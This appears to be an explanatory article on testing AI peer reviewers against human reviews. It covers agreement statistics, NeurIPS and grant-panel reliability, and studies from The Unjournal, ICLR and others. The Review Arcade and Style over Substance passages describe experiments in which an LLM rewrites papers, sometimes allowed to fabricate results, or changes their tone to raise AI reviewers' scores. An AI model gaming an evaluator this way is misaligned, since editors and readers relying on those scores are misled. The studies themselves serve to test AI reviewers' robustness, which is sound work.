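# Human peer review as an imperfect ground truth for judging automated research assessment

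## What it means to test an AI reviewer against human reviews

Peer review is the assessment of research by other specialists in the same field, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. Large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) can now read a whole paper and write a plausible critique, and developers have used them to build AI reviewers, which rate papers, criticise them, or do both. Researchers usually test an AI reviewer by comparing its output with what human experts wrote about the same paper. But human experts disagree with one another, overlook flaws and sometimes object to things that are fine. When the AI and the human differ, researchers can't tell from the comparison alone which of them is wrong.

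### How peer review works

When a researcher submits a paper, an editor (at a journal) or an area chair (at a conference) sends it to a few people who work on similar questions. Journals and conferences call them reviewers or referees; evaluator is a neutral word for both. Most work unpaid, and many are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or junior professors (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The reviewing load is growing. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, and the committee that oversees its reviewing tripled to 28,000 members.

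A review normally contains numbers and prose. The numbers are an overall score or recommendation, often separate scores for qualities such as soundness and novelty, and the reviewer's stated confidence. The prose is mostly criticisms. Each criticism is one objection to one aspect of the paper, such as that the control group isn't comparable or that the abstract claims more than the tables support. Reports vary enough in quality that editors at IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, grade each one from 1 to 5. According to IOP Publishing's *Reviewer report ratings* (2026), a top-graded report typically comments on nearly every section of the manuscript, compares the work with the existing literature and justifies its recommendation.

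The editor then decides. In Janeway, a program for running journals, the decision page shows the editor the evaluators' recommendations and their answers to the review form, and lets the editor accept the article, reject it, request revisions or open a new round of review. No formula connects the reviews to the choice. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, find no standard way to turn criteria into a recommendation, or several recommendations into a decision. Authors have to answer the criticisms, point by point at many journals. At conferences, the area chair often closes the process with a meta-review, a summary and recommendation written after the reviews and the authors' replies.

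### What AI reviewers produce, and where

An AI reviewer is given a paper and a set of instructions and, like a human reviewer, returns ratings, criticisms or both. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest deployment so far, at AAAI's 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones, with no score and no recommendation to accept or reject. The founders of the planned Alignment journal, who surveyed such experiments in 2026, put the cost at under a dollar a paper and the running time at under 24 hours. They also summarise a follow-up questionnaire that received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine qualities, but 49.4% of the evaluators said the AI missed things a human would have caught, while 46.6% said it caught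 things a human would struggle to find. The medical journal *NEJM AI* has also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as supplementary reviewers of clinical trials, and companies such as Refine sell reports for about $30 each.

Researchers disagree about how good AI reviews are compared with human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts "by every measure we could construct". They also cite two recent comparisons with opposite results. In one, human reports on 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were which, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. The bioinformatician Heng Li had found the AI reviews he saw clearly worse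 than human ones, and went through the literature to find out why others disagreed. At least part of the dispute is about how to judge a review, because the studies he describes in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) use quite different methods. In some, another AI picks the better review. In others, editors or the paper's authors judge the reviews, or researchers plant errors in papers and count how many each reviewer finds.

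### Ground truth and what stands in for it

Ground truth is the correct answer used to check a measurement. For a program that identifies birds in photographs, it is the species of the bird. Research papers seldom come with anything comparable. Wang and colleagues took ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and asked how much reliable evidence about each exists when the editor has to decide. They found the evidence relatively reliable only for completeness of reporting. They classed it as limited for technical soundness, methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility and ethics, and as unavailable for novelty, significance, fit with the venue and clarity. The classification of clarity is debatable, since a dozen test readers could settle a fair amount, but it is hard to see how anyone could verify a paper's significance in the month it arrives.

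Researchers use a reference standard, which stands in for the ground truth but has errors of its own. Doctors do the same when they test a new scan against a pathologist's reading of a biopsy. The two properties of a reference standard that matter most are reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely independent evaluators of the same paper agree, and validity is how well their scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. If evaluators all favoured papers from famous universities, their scores would be reliable but would measure fame instead of quality. Low reliability still limits validity, because two evaluators' scores can't both track quality closely if they are unrelated to each other.

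Published tests of AI reviewers don't always distinguish these ideas. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer-architecture submissions, lists "Human review is ground truth" among its assumptions, but grants in the same line that reviews are subjective and vary between reviewers. *MMReview* (2025), a set of test tasks for AI reviewers, uses the term "ground-truth score" for the number the AI has to predict. A test built on recent conference reviews may also partly compare AI with AI, since a 2025 AI conference found 21% of its peer reviews to be likely AI-generated, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

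### One missed criticism, three explanations

Suppose a paper reports that an after-school tutoring programme raised children's test scores. A human evaluator writes that a third of the children left before the final test, that those who left were probably the weaker pupils, and that nobody should trust the result. She places the paper at the 40th percentile of work in its field. An AI reviewer doesn't mention the children who left and places the paper at the 70th percentile.

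The evaluator may be right, in which case the AI overlooked a serious flaw. But if an appendix shows that the children who left had the same starting scores as those who stayed, and that they left the tutored and untutored groups at the same rate, her objection loses most of its force. The mistake is then hers, because she didn't read as far as the appendix. Or neither may have made a mistake. The evaluator may have asked whether a ministry should spend money based on this evidence, while the AI was instructed to compare the paper with others in the field, where losing a third of the pupils is common.

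A spreadsheet that scores the AI against the review records each of these cases the same way, as one missed criticism and 30 points of disagreement. Somebody has to go back to the paper to tell them apart. The same is true of an objection that only the AI raises, which could be a false alarm, a flaw the evaluator missed, or a point she noticed but thought too small to mention. Differences in standards are probably common, too. Wang and colleagues attribute them to evaluators' familiarity with the topic, expertise, ideas about which research is worth pursuing, preferences in method and style, effort, and means of checking a claim.

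### Comparing ratings

The simplest comparison uses numbers only. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, shows whether the AI and the humans put papers in the same order. One ranks the papers by each set of scores and, where there are no ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a paper's two ranks and n is the number of papers. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and a value near 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the AI's score and the human score, in points.

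An AI reviewer can do well on rank correlation and badly on average error, or the reverse. Suppose humans rate three papers 72, 70 and 68. An AI that rates them 92, 90 and 88 has a perfect rank correlation but an average error of 20 points. An AI that rates them 68, 70 and 72 has an average error of under 3 points but puts the papers in reverse order. An editor who wants to pick the best papers would care about the order, while a funder who reads a score as a statement about quality also needs the level to be right. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, report both measures, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

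Some studies compare review scores with the final decision to accept or reject. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) does this for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, averaged human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and averaged AI scores 0.710. On papers with at least two of each, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751. These results are decent evidence of which scores agree with the conference's decisions but weaker evidence of which scores reflect quality, because chairs see the reviews when they decide, and a score that helped produce a decision will naturally predict it.

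### Comparing criticisms

It is hard to tell from ratings whether an AI reviewer understood the paper, so other studies compare the criticisms. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the reference standard's criticisms that the AI reviewer also raised. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that are sound according to the reference standard. If two evaluators make five distinct criticisms of the tutoring paper and the AI's list includes three of them, coverage is 60%. If the AI made twelve criticisms and only those three match the evaluators', precision is 25%.

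The *Grant Proposal* from The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions expert reviews, describes precision in terms of how many of the AI's points are valid and how many are false positives. Klotzbücher and colleagues, whose paper comes from the same project, calculate it as the share of the AI's points that match at least one human point. These definitions are equivalent only if the human evaluators together found every valid criticism.

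Both measures also need a matching step to decide whether two differently worded criticisms make the same point. Counting shared words works badly because people can express a valid objection in many ways. Researchers therefore use human readers or, more cheaply, an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two criticisms match or whether a criticism is good. The results depend heavily on how strict the judge is. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* sorts human comments into same, partial and missed, and counts a partial match as a hit. Klotzbücher and colleagues had the model GPT-5.2 Pro give match scores and counted any score of 30% or higher as a match.

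The Unjournal describes a case in which an LLM judge matched two different criticisms of a forecasting study by Dullaghan and Zhang. The human criticism was about an error in converting units, while the AI objected to the wording of a question about the cost of amino acids, a problem Dullaghan and Zhang had already acknowledged. The judge rated the agreement between the two at 90%. Coverage for that paper was 88%, which The Unjournal suspects overstates the overlap.

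### The Unjournal

The Unjournal is a useful case to follow in detail because it pays its evaluators, asks them all for the same ratings and publishes the results. It is a US nonprofit, led by the economist David Reinstein, that evaluates research mainly in economics and other quantitative social science but doesn't accept or reject it. According to The Unjournal's *We are not a journal!*, the research it evaluates is already online elsewhere, and authors can still submit the same paper to a journal.

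According to The Unjournal's *Evaluation Process*, the whole procedure takes seven to ten weeks. The team chooses a paper, often for its bearing on global priorities, and contacts the authors. An evaluation manager recruits experts, usually two, who have at least five weeks to evaluate the paper and may sign their work or stay anonymous. The authors then have about two weeks to respond. The manager uses the reports and the response to write a synthesis of the main findings, agreements and disagreements, though The Unjournal's *Evaluation manager process* calls this optional. The Unjournal publishes the reports, ratings, response and any synthesis together online.

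Besides a written report, The Unjournal's *Guidelines for evaluators* ask for seven ratings from 0 to 100:

- overall assessment
- claims and the strength of the evidence
- methods
- contribution to knowledge and practice
- logic and communication
- openness and replicability
- relevance to global priorities and usefulness to practitioners

Each rating is a percentile. A 70 means the paper is better than 70% of the serious research in the same area that the evaluator has come across in the last three years. The evaluator also gives a 90% credible interval, the smallest range that they believe is 90% likely to contain the true value. Nobody can look up the true value for most of the ratings, so the guidelines define it as the value one would choose with "complete evidence, knowledge, and wisdom". Two evaluators sometimes rate the same paper 30 or 40 points apart.

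Evaluators also rate the paper on a scale of journal tiers from 0 (won't publish) to 5 (a top journal), once for where it should appear and once for where they predict it will. The Unjournal's *A first look at Unjournal's data* notes that only the prediction has an observable ground truth. That ground truth is the journals' decision, which may differ from what the paper deserved.

Each package currently costs about $1,700, according to the grant proposal. Roughly half pays two evaluators $350 to $450 each, and the rest covers management, incentives for authors and overhead. By the proposal's estimate, the cost might fall to about $400 if an AI reviewer could reliably replace some of the human effort. The current cost helps explain why a typical paper has two evaluators rather than ten, even though ten would provide a much steadier reference standard.

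The proposal acknowledges in a footnote that human reviews, "even from vetted, incentivized experts, are not a 'ground truth' about research quality", but a few pages later its case for funding calls the same evaluations "a unique ground truth for benchmarking AI reasoning". The footnote is more accurate, and Klotzbücher and colleagues follow it by treating the evaluations as a noisy reference signal.

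### Six candidates for the standard

Many tests use the reviews as written, although *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) objects that AI reviewers trained this way inherit the humans' subjectivity and occasional errors. A statistical approach treats each review as a noisy measurement and uses the disagreement among evaluators to estimate how much agreement to expect from an AI. The Unjournal gives special weight to consensus critiques, which more than one evaluator raised or a manager's synthesis treats as shared. Other researchers count a criticism as sound if the authors conceded it or the editor acted on it. A more expensive method is to hire new experts to check each human or AI criticism against the paper. Tests can also set the reviews aside and use outside evidence, such as the journal that eventually published the paper or errors that researchers planted in it.

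## The view that human reviews are the right standard

Most tests of AI reviewers use the human reviews as they stand, and there is a good case for doing so. Reviewers work in the field, so they know which shortcuts are normal there and which ones invalidate a result. Editors and funders also act on what reviewers wrote, not on an ideal assessment that nobody has made. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) takes this position explicitly. Participants in the AAAI trial rated the AI reviews favourably, but Hatzel and colleagues object that such ratings don't show whether the AI reached the same judgements as human reviewers. They reason that if human reviews are the gold standard, agreement with those reviews becomes one of the main measures of whether an AI review is usable.

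Human reviews are also easy to get. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so anyone can collect thousands of expert opinions for free. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) used a laptop to compare three AI models with human reviewers in about three days, for roughly $300 in model fees. The alternatives cost far more. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) say that a direct evaluation by experienced, independent reviewers would have strengthened their study, but they couldn't afford one.

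### Imitating reviewers and assessing papers

Predicting what reviewers will say is a legitimate goal in itself. A doctoral student about to submit a paper wants to know which objections to expect, including mistaken ones, because she will have to answer those too. For her purpose, the actual reviews are the ground truth, though only a sample of it, since other reviewers might have raised other points.

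Finding what is wrong with a paper is a different goal from predicting its reviews. Whether a paper is wrong depends on its data, proofs and code, and a review is only someone's report on them. The two goals coincide to the extent that reviewers are right and thorough. But a system could also predict reviews well by learning reviewers' habits, and a system that finds a sign error in an appendix no reviewer opened would, if anything, predict the reviews slightly less well.

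### Predicting acceptance from the number of equations

Researchers started by imitating human reviews because for a long time nothing else was feasible. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) released the first public collection of peer reviews for research use. It contains about 14,700 paper drafts with accept or reject decisions, and 10,700 expert reviews of some 3,000 of the papers. Kang and colleagues guessed the decisions for 11,778 preprints by checking whether each paper had appeared at a leading venue and labelling the others "probably rejected".

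Kang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a paper was accepted from features such as the length of its title, the number of equations and the words in the abstract. On papers from ICLR 2017, the best classifier was right 65.3% of the time, against 57.6% for always guessing "reject". On three categories of preprints, the gain over that baseline ranged from 0.5 to 6.8 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that their models weren't sophisticated enough to assess the quality of the work. Removing one of the most useful features, whether the paper had an appendix, lowered accuracy on ICLR papers by 5.4 points. Strong papers may tend to have appendices, or appendices may impress reviewers, and accuracy at predicting decisions can't show which explanation is right.

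The same dataset includes 275 reviews from a 2017 computational-linguistics conference. In these reviews, the overall recommendation correlated at 0.59 with the score for substance, which mainly concerned the amount of work, and at 0.01 with the score for soundness. A system that copied these reviewers perfectly would therefore give recommendations almost uncorrelated with its own soundness scores. Authors and reviewers had volunteered these reviews, so they may not be typical.

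*MOPRD* (2022), which presents a later dataset covering several disciplines, lists several successors to PeerRead, again mostly for predicting acceptance or scores. Researchers could not compare the criticisms themselves at scale until models could write a review and recognise the same point in different words. Counting shared words is a poor way to detect such matches.

### GPT-4 against the reviewers of 4,805 papers

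Many later studies build on the comparison in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in *NEJM AI* in 2024). The researchers gave GPT-4 text from 3,096 accepted papers in 15 *Nature* family journals and 1,709 accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 received no figures and only the first 6,500 tokens (word fragments) of each paper. This limit was long enough for the average ICLR paper but only about half of the average *Nature* paper.

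GPT-4 then split every review, human or AI, into a list of criticisms and looked for pairs that made the same point. It rated the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10, and Liang and colleagues kept those rated 7 or higher because the lower-rated pairs often looked wrong to human readers. To check the matching, they labelled 12,035 pairs by hand. About 78% of the pairs GPT-4 matched were correct, and it found 88% of the real matches.

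Liang and colleagues' main measure, the hit rate, is |A∩B| / |A|, the share of the criticisms in list A that also appear in list B. When A is the AI's list and B is one reviewer's, the hit rate is precision with that reviewer as the reference standard. As a human baseline, they calculated the same hit rate between two reviewers of the same paper, cutting the first reviewer's list to the length of GPT-4's so that neither list gained from being longer.

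| Criticisms compared | *Nature* journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one reviewer | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| Two reviewers | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4 and any of the paper's reviewers | 57.55% | 77.18% |
| GPT-4's review of another paper and one reviewer | 0.43% | 3.91% |

The last row rules out an obvious worry, that GPT-4 wrote vague comments that would suit any paper. By this measure it agreed with a reviewer about as often as a second reviewer did. Agreement was higher on weak papers. For rejected ICLR papers the hit rate was 47.09% for GPT-4 and 43.80% between reviewers, against 30.63% and 23.54% for the papers chosen for talks, the top 5% of those accepted. (The abstract gives 43.80% as GPT-4's figure, apparently by mistake.)

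The result looks less impressive when measured by the share of reviewers' criticisms that GPT-4 also raised. For criticisms that only one *Nature* reviewer made, that share was 11.39%. GPT-4 also differed from reviewers in emphasis, which a hit rate doesn't measure. In a hand-labelled sample of ICLR criticisms, it commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as reviewers did, and on novelty about a tenth as often.

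The *Nature* papers were also the published versions, which the authors had revised in response to the reviews, so GPT-4 could hardly identify flaws they had already fixed. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, adds a check on 408 preprints of papers submitted to the same family of journals. In its comparison of models on 1,000 papers, two versions of GPT-4 gave very similar results, while the open models Llama 2 and Falcon did significantly worse.

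Fichtl and colleagues updated the design with newer models and with manuscripts as reviewers saw them, 50 from ICLR 2026 and 31 from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5 recovered 52% of the reviewers' pooled criticisms at ICLR and 33% at the journal, while a single human reviewer recovered 27% and 14% of the other reviewers' criticisms. Most of GPT-5's advantage came from length, since it made a median of 36 points per review, compared with 11 for humans. When the lists were of equal length, GPT-5 recovered about as many criticisms as a human did. It recovered 46% of the criticisms classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones.

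The study also gives a reason for keeping humans as the standard. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the ICLR reviews from 1 to 7, and it gave its own reviews an average of 6.7, those of Qwen3 5.8 and the human ones 3.5. These grades alone would have made Qwen3 look like a good reviewer, but Qwen3's ratings of the same papers had almost no correlation with the human ratings (ρ = 0.09), compared with ρ = 0.60 for GPT-5's ratings.

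### Ratings and decisions at ICLR 2026

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. The conference had accepted 100 for talks (orals), accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. They matched the three groups by topic so that a popular topic couldn't explain a difference in ratings. They also removed the decision from each PDF, turned off web search and gave every model the same instructions and the conference's rating scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

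All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The median fell from 6 to 4 for GPT-5.4, Claude and the human reviewers, and from 8 to 6 for Gemini, which gave 16 rejected papers an 8. Only the human ratings separated orals from posters, with medians of 6.5 for orals, 5.33 for posters and 4 for rejected papers.

The results are too weak to conclude that AI reviewers can spot a bad paper but not an excellent one, and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez don't draw that conclusion. The human score averages several reviewers' ratings, so it can take values such as 5.33, while each model gave one rating on a coarse scale. The chairs who picked the orals had also seen the human ratings. The reported test statistics and p-values for accepted against rejected papers fit groups of 100 and 50, not 200 and 100, so the tests may have used only half the sample. That would make a real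 difference between orals and posters easier to miss.

The models and the human reviewers also differed in their written criticisms. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses into 14 themes by meaning. Missing comparisons with rival methods came up more often in the models' reviews, and computing costs came up more often in the human reviews. A model could therefore give the same rating as the reviewers for different reasons.

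### Review Arcade: can authors raise the AI's score?

Hatzel and colleagues used 984 papers from the 2024 and 2025 cycles of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational-linguistics conferences. About a third were rejected papers, which are scarce in such datasets. Six models, from the open Gemma-3-27B to GPT-5.4, reviewed each paper under five prompts and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

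In absolute terms, the scores were poor. The best combination of model and prompt, which used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, missed the average human score by 0.65 points, while giving every paper a 2.5 would miss it by 0.68. *Beyond Rating* (2026) cautions that a low rating error doesn't guarantee a useful review. Giving every paper a 2.5 is an example, since it has nearly the same error as the best combination but doesn't distinguish between papers.

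Correlations were more favourable to the AI. Averaged over the prompts, Qwen3.6-35B had a correlation of 0.281 with human scores, slightly above the 0.264 between human reviewers. But Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the closest human score, which favours the AI, and 0.264 is itself a weak correlation. The AI scores were also unstable. When the four open models reviewed a paper three times with the same prompt, at least one score differed from the others in 40.5% of cases.

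The second half of the study tests what happens when authors write for the AI. For ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed a paper and a second copy of the model edited it in response. Under the strictest instructions, which allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. But 27% of papers also scored higher by chance after ten rounds with no edits. The edits had a real but small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Oddly, allowing the model to fabricate results worked less well. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that the invented material made the papers inconsistent, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much.

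No human reviewers read the edited papers, so some of the papers may really have improved. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating style. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a more confident and a more hesitant tone, with instructions to leave the claims and results alone. All six AI reviewers they tested gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence.

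Both experiments show a limit of the gold-standard method, even if the goal is only to imitate human reviewers. The method measures agreement on past submissions, whose authors weren't writing for that AI. Once authors do write for it, its scores may drift from those a human would give, and comparisons with old reviews wouldn't reveal the drift.

### Copied errors and omitted points

The main objection is that the method rewards an AI for repeating reviewers' mistakes and penalises it for sound points they left out, so an AI that surpassed its reviewers would score lower than one that copied them. If a reviewer wrongly says that a paper lacks a control group, an AI that says the same is marked correct. If the AI instead finds a real coding error that no reviewer noticed, its precision falls. *CoCoReviewBench* adds that human reviews often skip whole categories of criticism and sometimes contradict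 one another, in which case at least one reviewer must be wrong.

Shared biases are harder to notice than single mistakes. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that writing style sways human reviewers as well as automated ones. To the extent that both prefer confident prose, the bias raises their agreement and so improves the automated reviewer's score on a test of agreement.

Liang and colleagues' own survey offers some evidence that human reviewers miss points. Of the 308 researchers surveyed, who had received GPT-4's comments on their own papers, 65.3% thought the comments offered, at least to some extent, perspectives that human reviewers had overlooked or underplayed. One said GPT-4 had named limitations that the authors knew about but the reviewers hadn't mentioned. The respondents had volunteered, and a comment can seem new to them without being correct. But if even a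 modest share of these points were sound, the hit rate counted good criticisms as failures. In *ReviewEval*, Kirtani, Garg and colleagues (2025) complain that existing measures mostly reward similarity to human reviews, and they add separate scores for factual accuracy, depth and practical advice.

Defenders reply that nobody should expect a perfect match. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez write that papers needn't have a single objectively correct score, and that researchers should compare an AI with the variation among actual reviewers. Liang and colleagues' human baseline serves this purpose. Such a comparison also weakens the complaint about copying, since an AI gains nothing by repeating one reviewer's mistake when it is compared with reviewers who didn't make it. The comparison doesn't help with mistakes that reviewers share, or with flaws that all of them missed. Researchers also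 can't tell from a hit rate of 30% whether the other 70% of the AI's points were worthless. Fichtl and colleagues, who call agreement with reviewers an imperfect gold standard, say that someone has to verify those points independently.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also limit their claim, writing that the models' failure to separate orals from posters shows a lack of alignment with the conference's decisions and doesn't prove that the models can't recognise excellent science. This is a fair defence of their study, but it supports human reviews as the standard for imitation and leaves open how to test whether an AI can assess a paper.

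## How far expert evaluators agree, and what they miss

Human reviews can be a standard for assessing papers only to the extent that reviewers are right. For most papers nobody can check this directly, but researchers can test whether independent reviewers of the same paper reach similar verdicts, and whether reviewers notice errors planted in a manuscript. Studies of agreement between reviewers go back to the 1960s.

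### Agreement among journal reviewers

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Half of the results were intraclass correlations (ICCs). An ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts. An ICC of 1 means reviewers always give the same manuscript the same rating, and 0 means one reviewer's rating doesn't help predict another's. The average ICC was 0.34 if true reliability is assumed to differ between studies, and 0.23 if it is assumed to be the same in all of them. So about two thirds to three quarters of the variation came from differences between reviewers or from chance.

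Other studies used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement on categories such as "accept" and "reject" exceeds chance. The average kappa across these studies was 0.17, and perfect agreement would be 1.

Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement deserve less trust, so the lower average may be closer to the truth.

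### Grant panels

Grant reviewers judge plans instead of finished papers, but the work is similar and some of the samples are much larger. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

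In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report that individual reviewers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08, barely above chance. After panel discussion, alpha rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them, so reviewers had come to agree with their own panel but not with other panels. Conferences usually publish the scores that reviewers settle on after reading each other's reviews, so some of the agreement in those scores may also come from reviewers influencing one another.

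The finding of no agreement at all is probably too bleak. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that the applications in the NIH study were all strong, and proposals of similar quality are harder to rank. Using real NIH data, they show that a sample containing only the best fifth of proposals can produce an estimate of zero agreement even when reviewers agree to some extent over the full range. A later experiment avoided this problem by having 412 scientists each review three proposals from a set of 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded. Agreement was still low on every official NIH criterion.

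The most extensive recent data come from Norway. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four funders. The reliability of a single review, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised reliability to 0.50–0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would have required 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

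There are exceptions. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists one reliability of 0.80, alongside others of 0.19 to 0.23 from several funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers an EU grant programme, reports very high agreement even before the reviewers conferred. This may partly reflect how the researchers measured agreement. According to Hesselberg and colleagues, the Marie Curie study used the average distance, in points, between a reviewer's score and the mean score for the application. At one of the Norwegian funders, this distance was the smallest of the four, at 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, yet the ICC was also the lowest. Its reviewers gave most applications similar scores. If every reviewer gave every application a 5, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would not help a funder choose between applications.

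### Two committees for the same paper

An editor or area chair could in principle correct for unreliable reviews. Testing whether they do requires repeating the whole process, which the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have done twice.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This last figure is rough because it rests on so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept somewhere between 38% and a little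 over 60% of the papers accepted by the first.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%). Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. As before, the other committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that one committee accepted. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common.

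Nobody seems to have repeated the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, uses 134,912 public reviews to estimate that a second committee would have changed the decision on 20–25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025. The estimate comes from a simulation by a single independent researcher, and it appears to underestimate disagreement somewhat. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number at NeurIPS 2021, the simulation predicts 21.9% disagreement for papers that weren't withdrawn, while the experiment found 26.6%. Letting the simulated chairs' decisions vary at random closes most of the gap. Huang finds no reliable evidence that decisions have become more arbitrary over the years.

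### How much of a score reviewers share

Cortes and Lawrence also split each 2014 review score into three parts:

score = f + b + ε

Here f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Leaving leniency aside, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

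Even that estimate may overstate how much reviewers have in common. Cortes and Lawrence treat it as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But averaging three reviewers' scores cancels out much of their personal opinion, so the model implies a correlation of about 0.75 between committees, from 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3). A correlation of 0.55 fits better with a shared part of about 0.3. Huang gets a similar value from the 2021 experiment, 0.26 or 0.32 depending on the number of reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate may be higher because reviewers' scores converge during discussion, and a model of this kind counts that convergence as a shared perception of quality.

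With that adjustment, the evidence is fairly consistent. The reliability of a single review is roughly 0.2 to 0.35 at journals, Norwegian funders and NeurIPS, and Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation in the same range between reviewers in computational linguistics.

Cortes and Lawrence call f the objective quality of the paper, but it also includes any bias that all reviewers share, such as a tendency to overrate papers on a fashionable topic. They acknowledge the problem, noting that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

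### Weak papers and strong papers

A common view is that reviewers can recognise bad work but can't tell good work from excellent work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. The NeurIPS 2021 results look similar, but only before accounting for the agreement expected by chance.

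| First committee's decision | Second committee agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 85% | 77% |
| Accept | 49% | 23% |

Rejections are more repeatable mainly because there are more of them. In both rows, the real committees disagreed roughly a third less often than random committees would have. The NeurIPS decisions are therefore not evidence of any special skill at spotting weak papers. The grant figures may have the same explanation, since few applications scored well enough to count as fundable.

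Correlations between scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the acceptance rate in this way. Hatzel and colleagues found that reviewers' scores correlated at 0.408 for rejected papers and 0.210 for accepted ones, though only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review.

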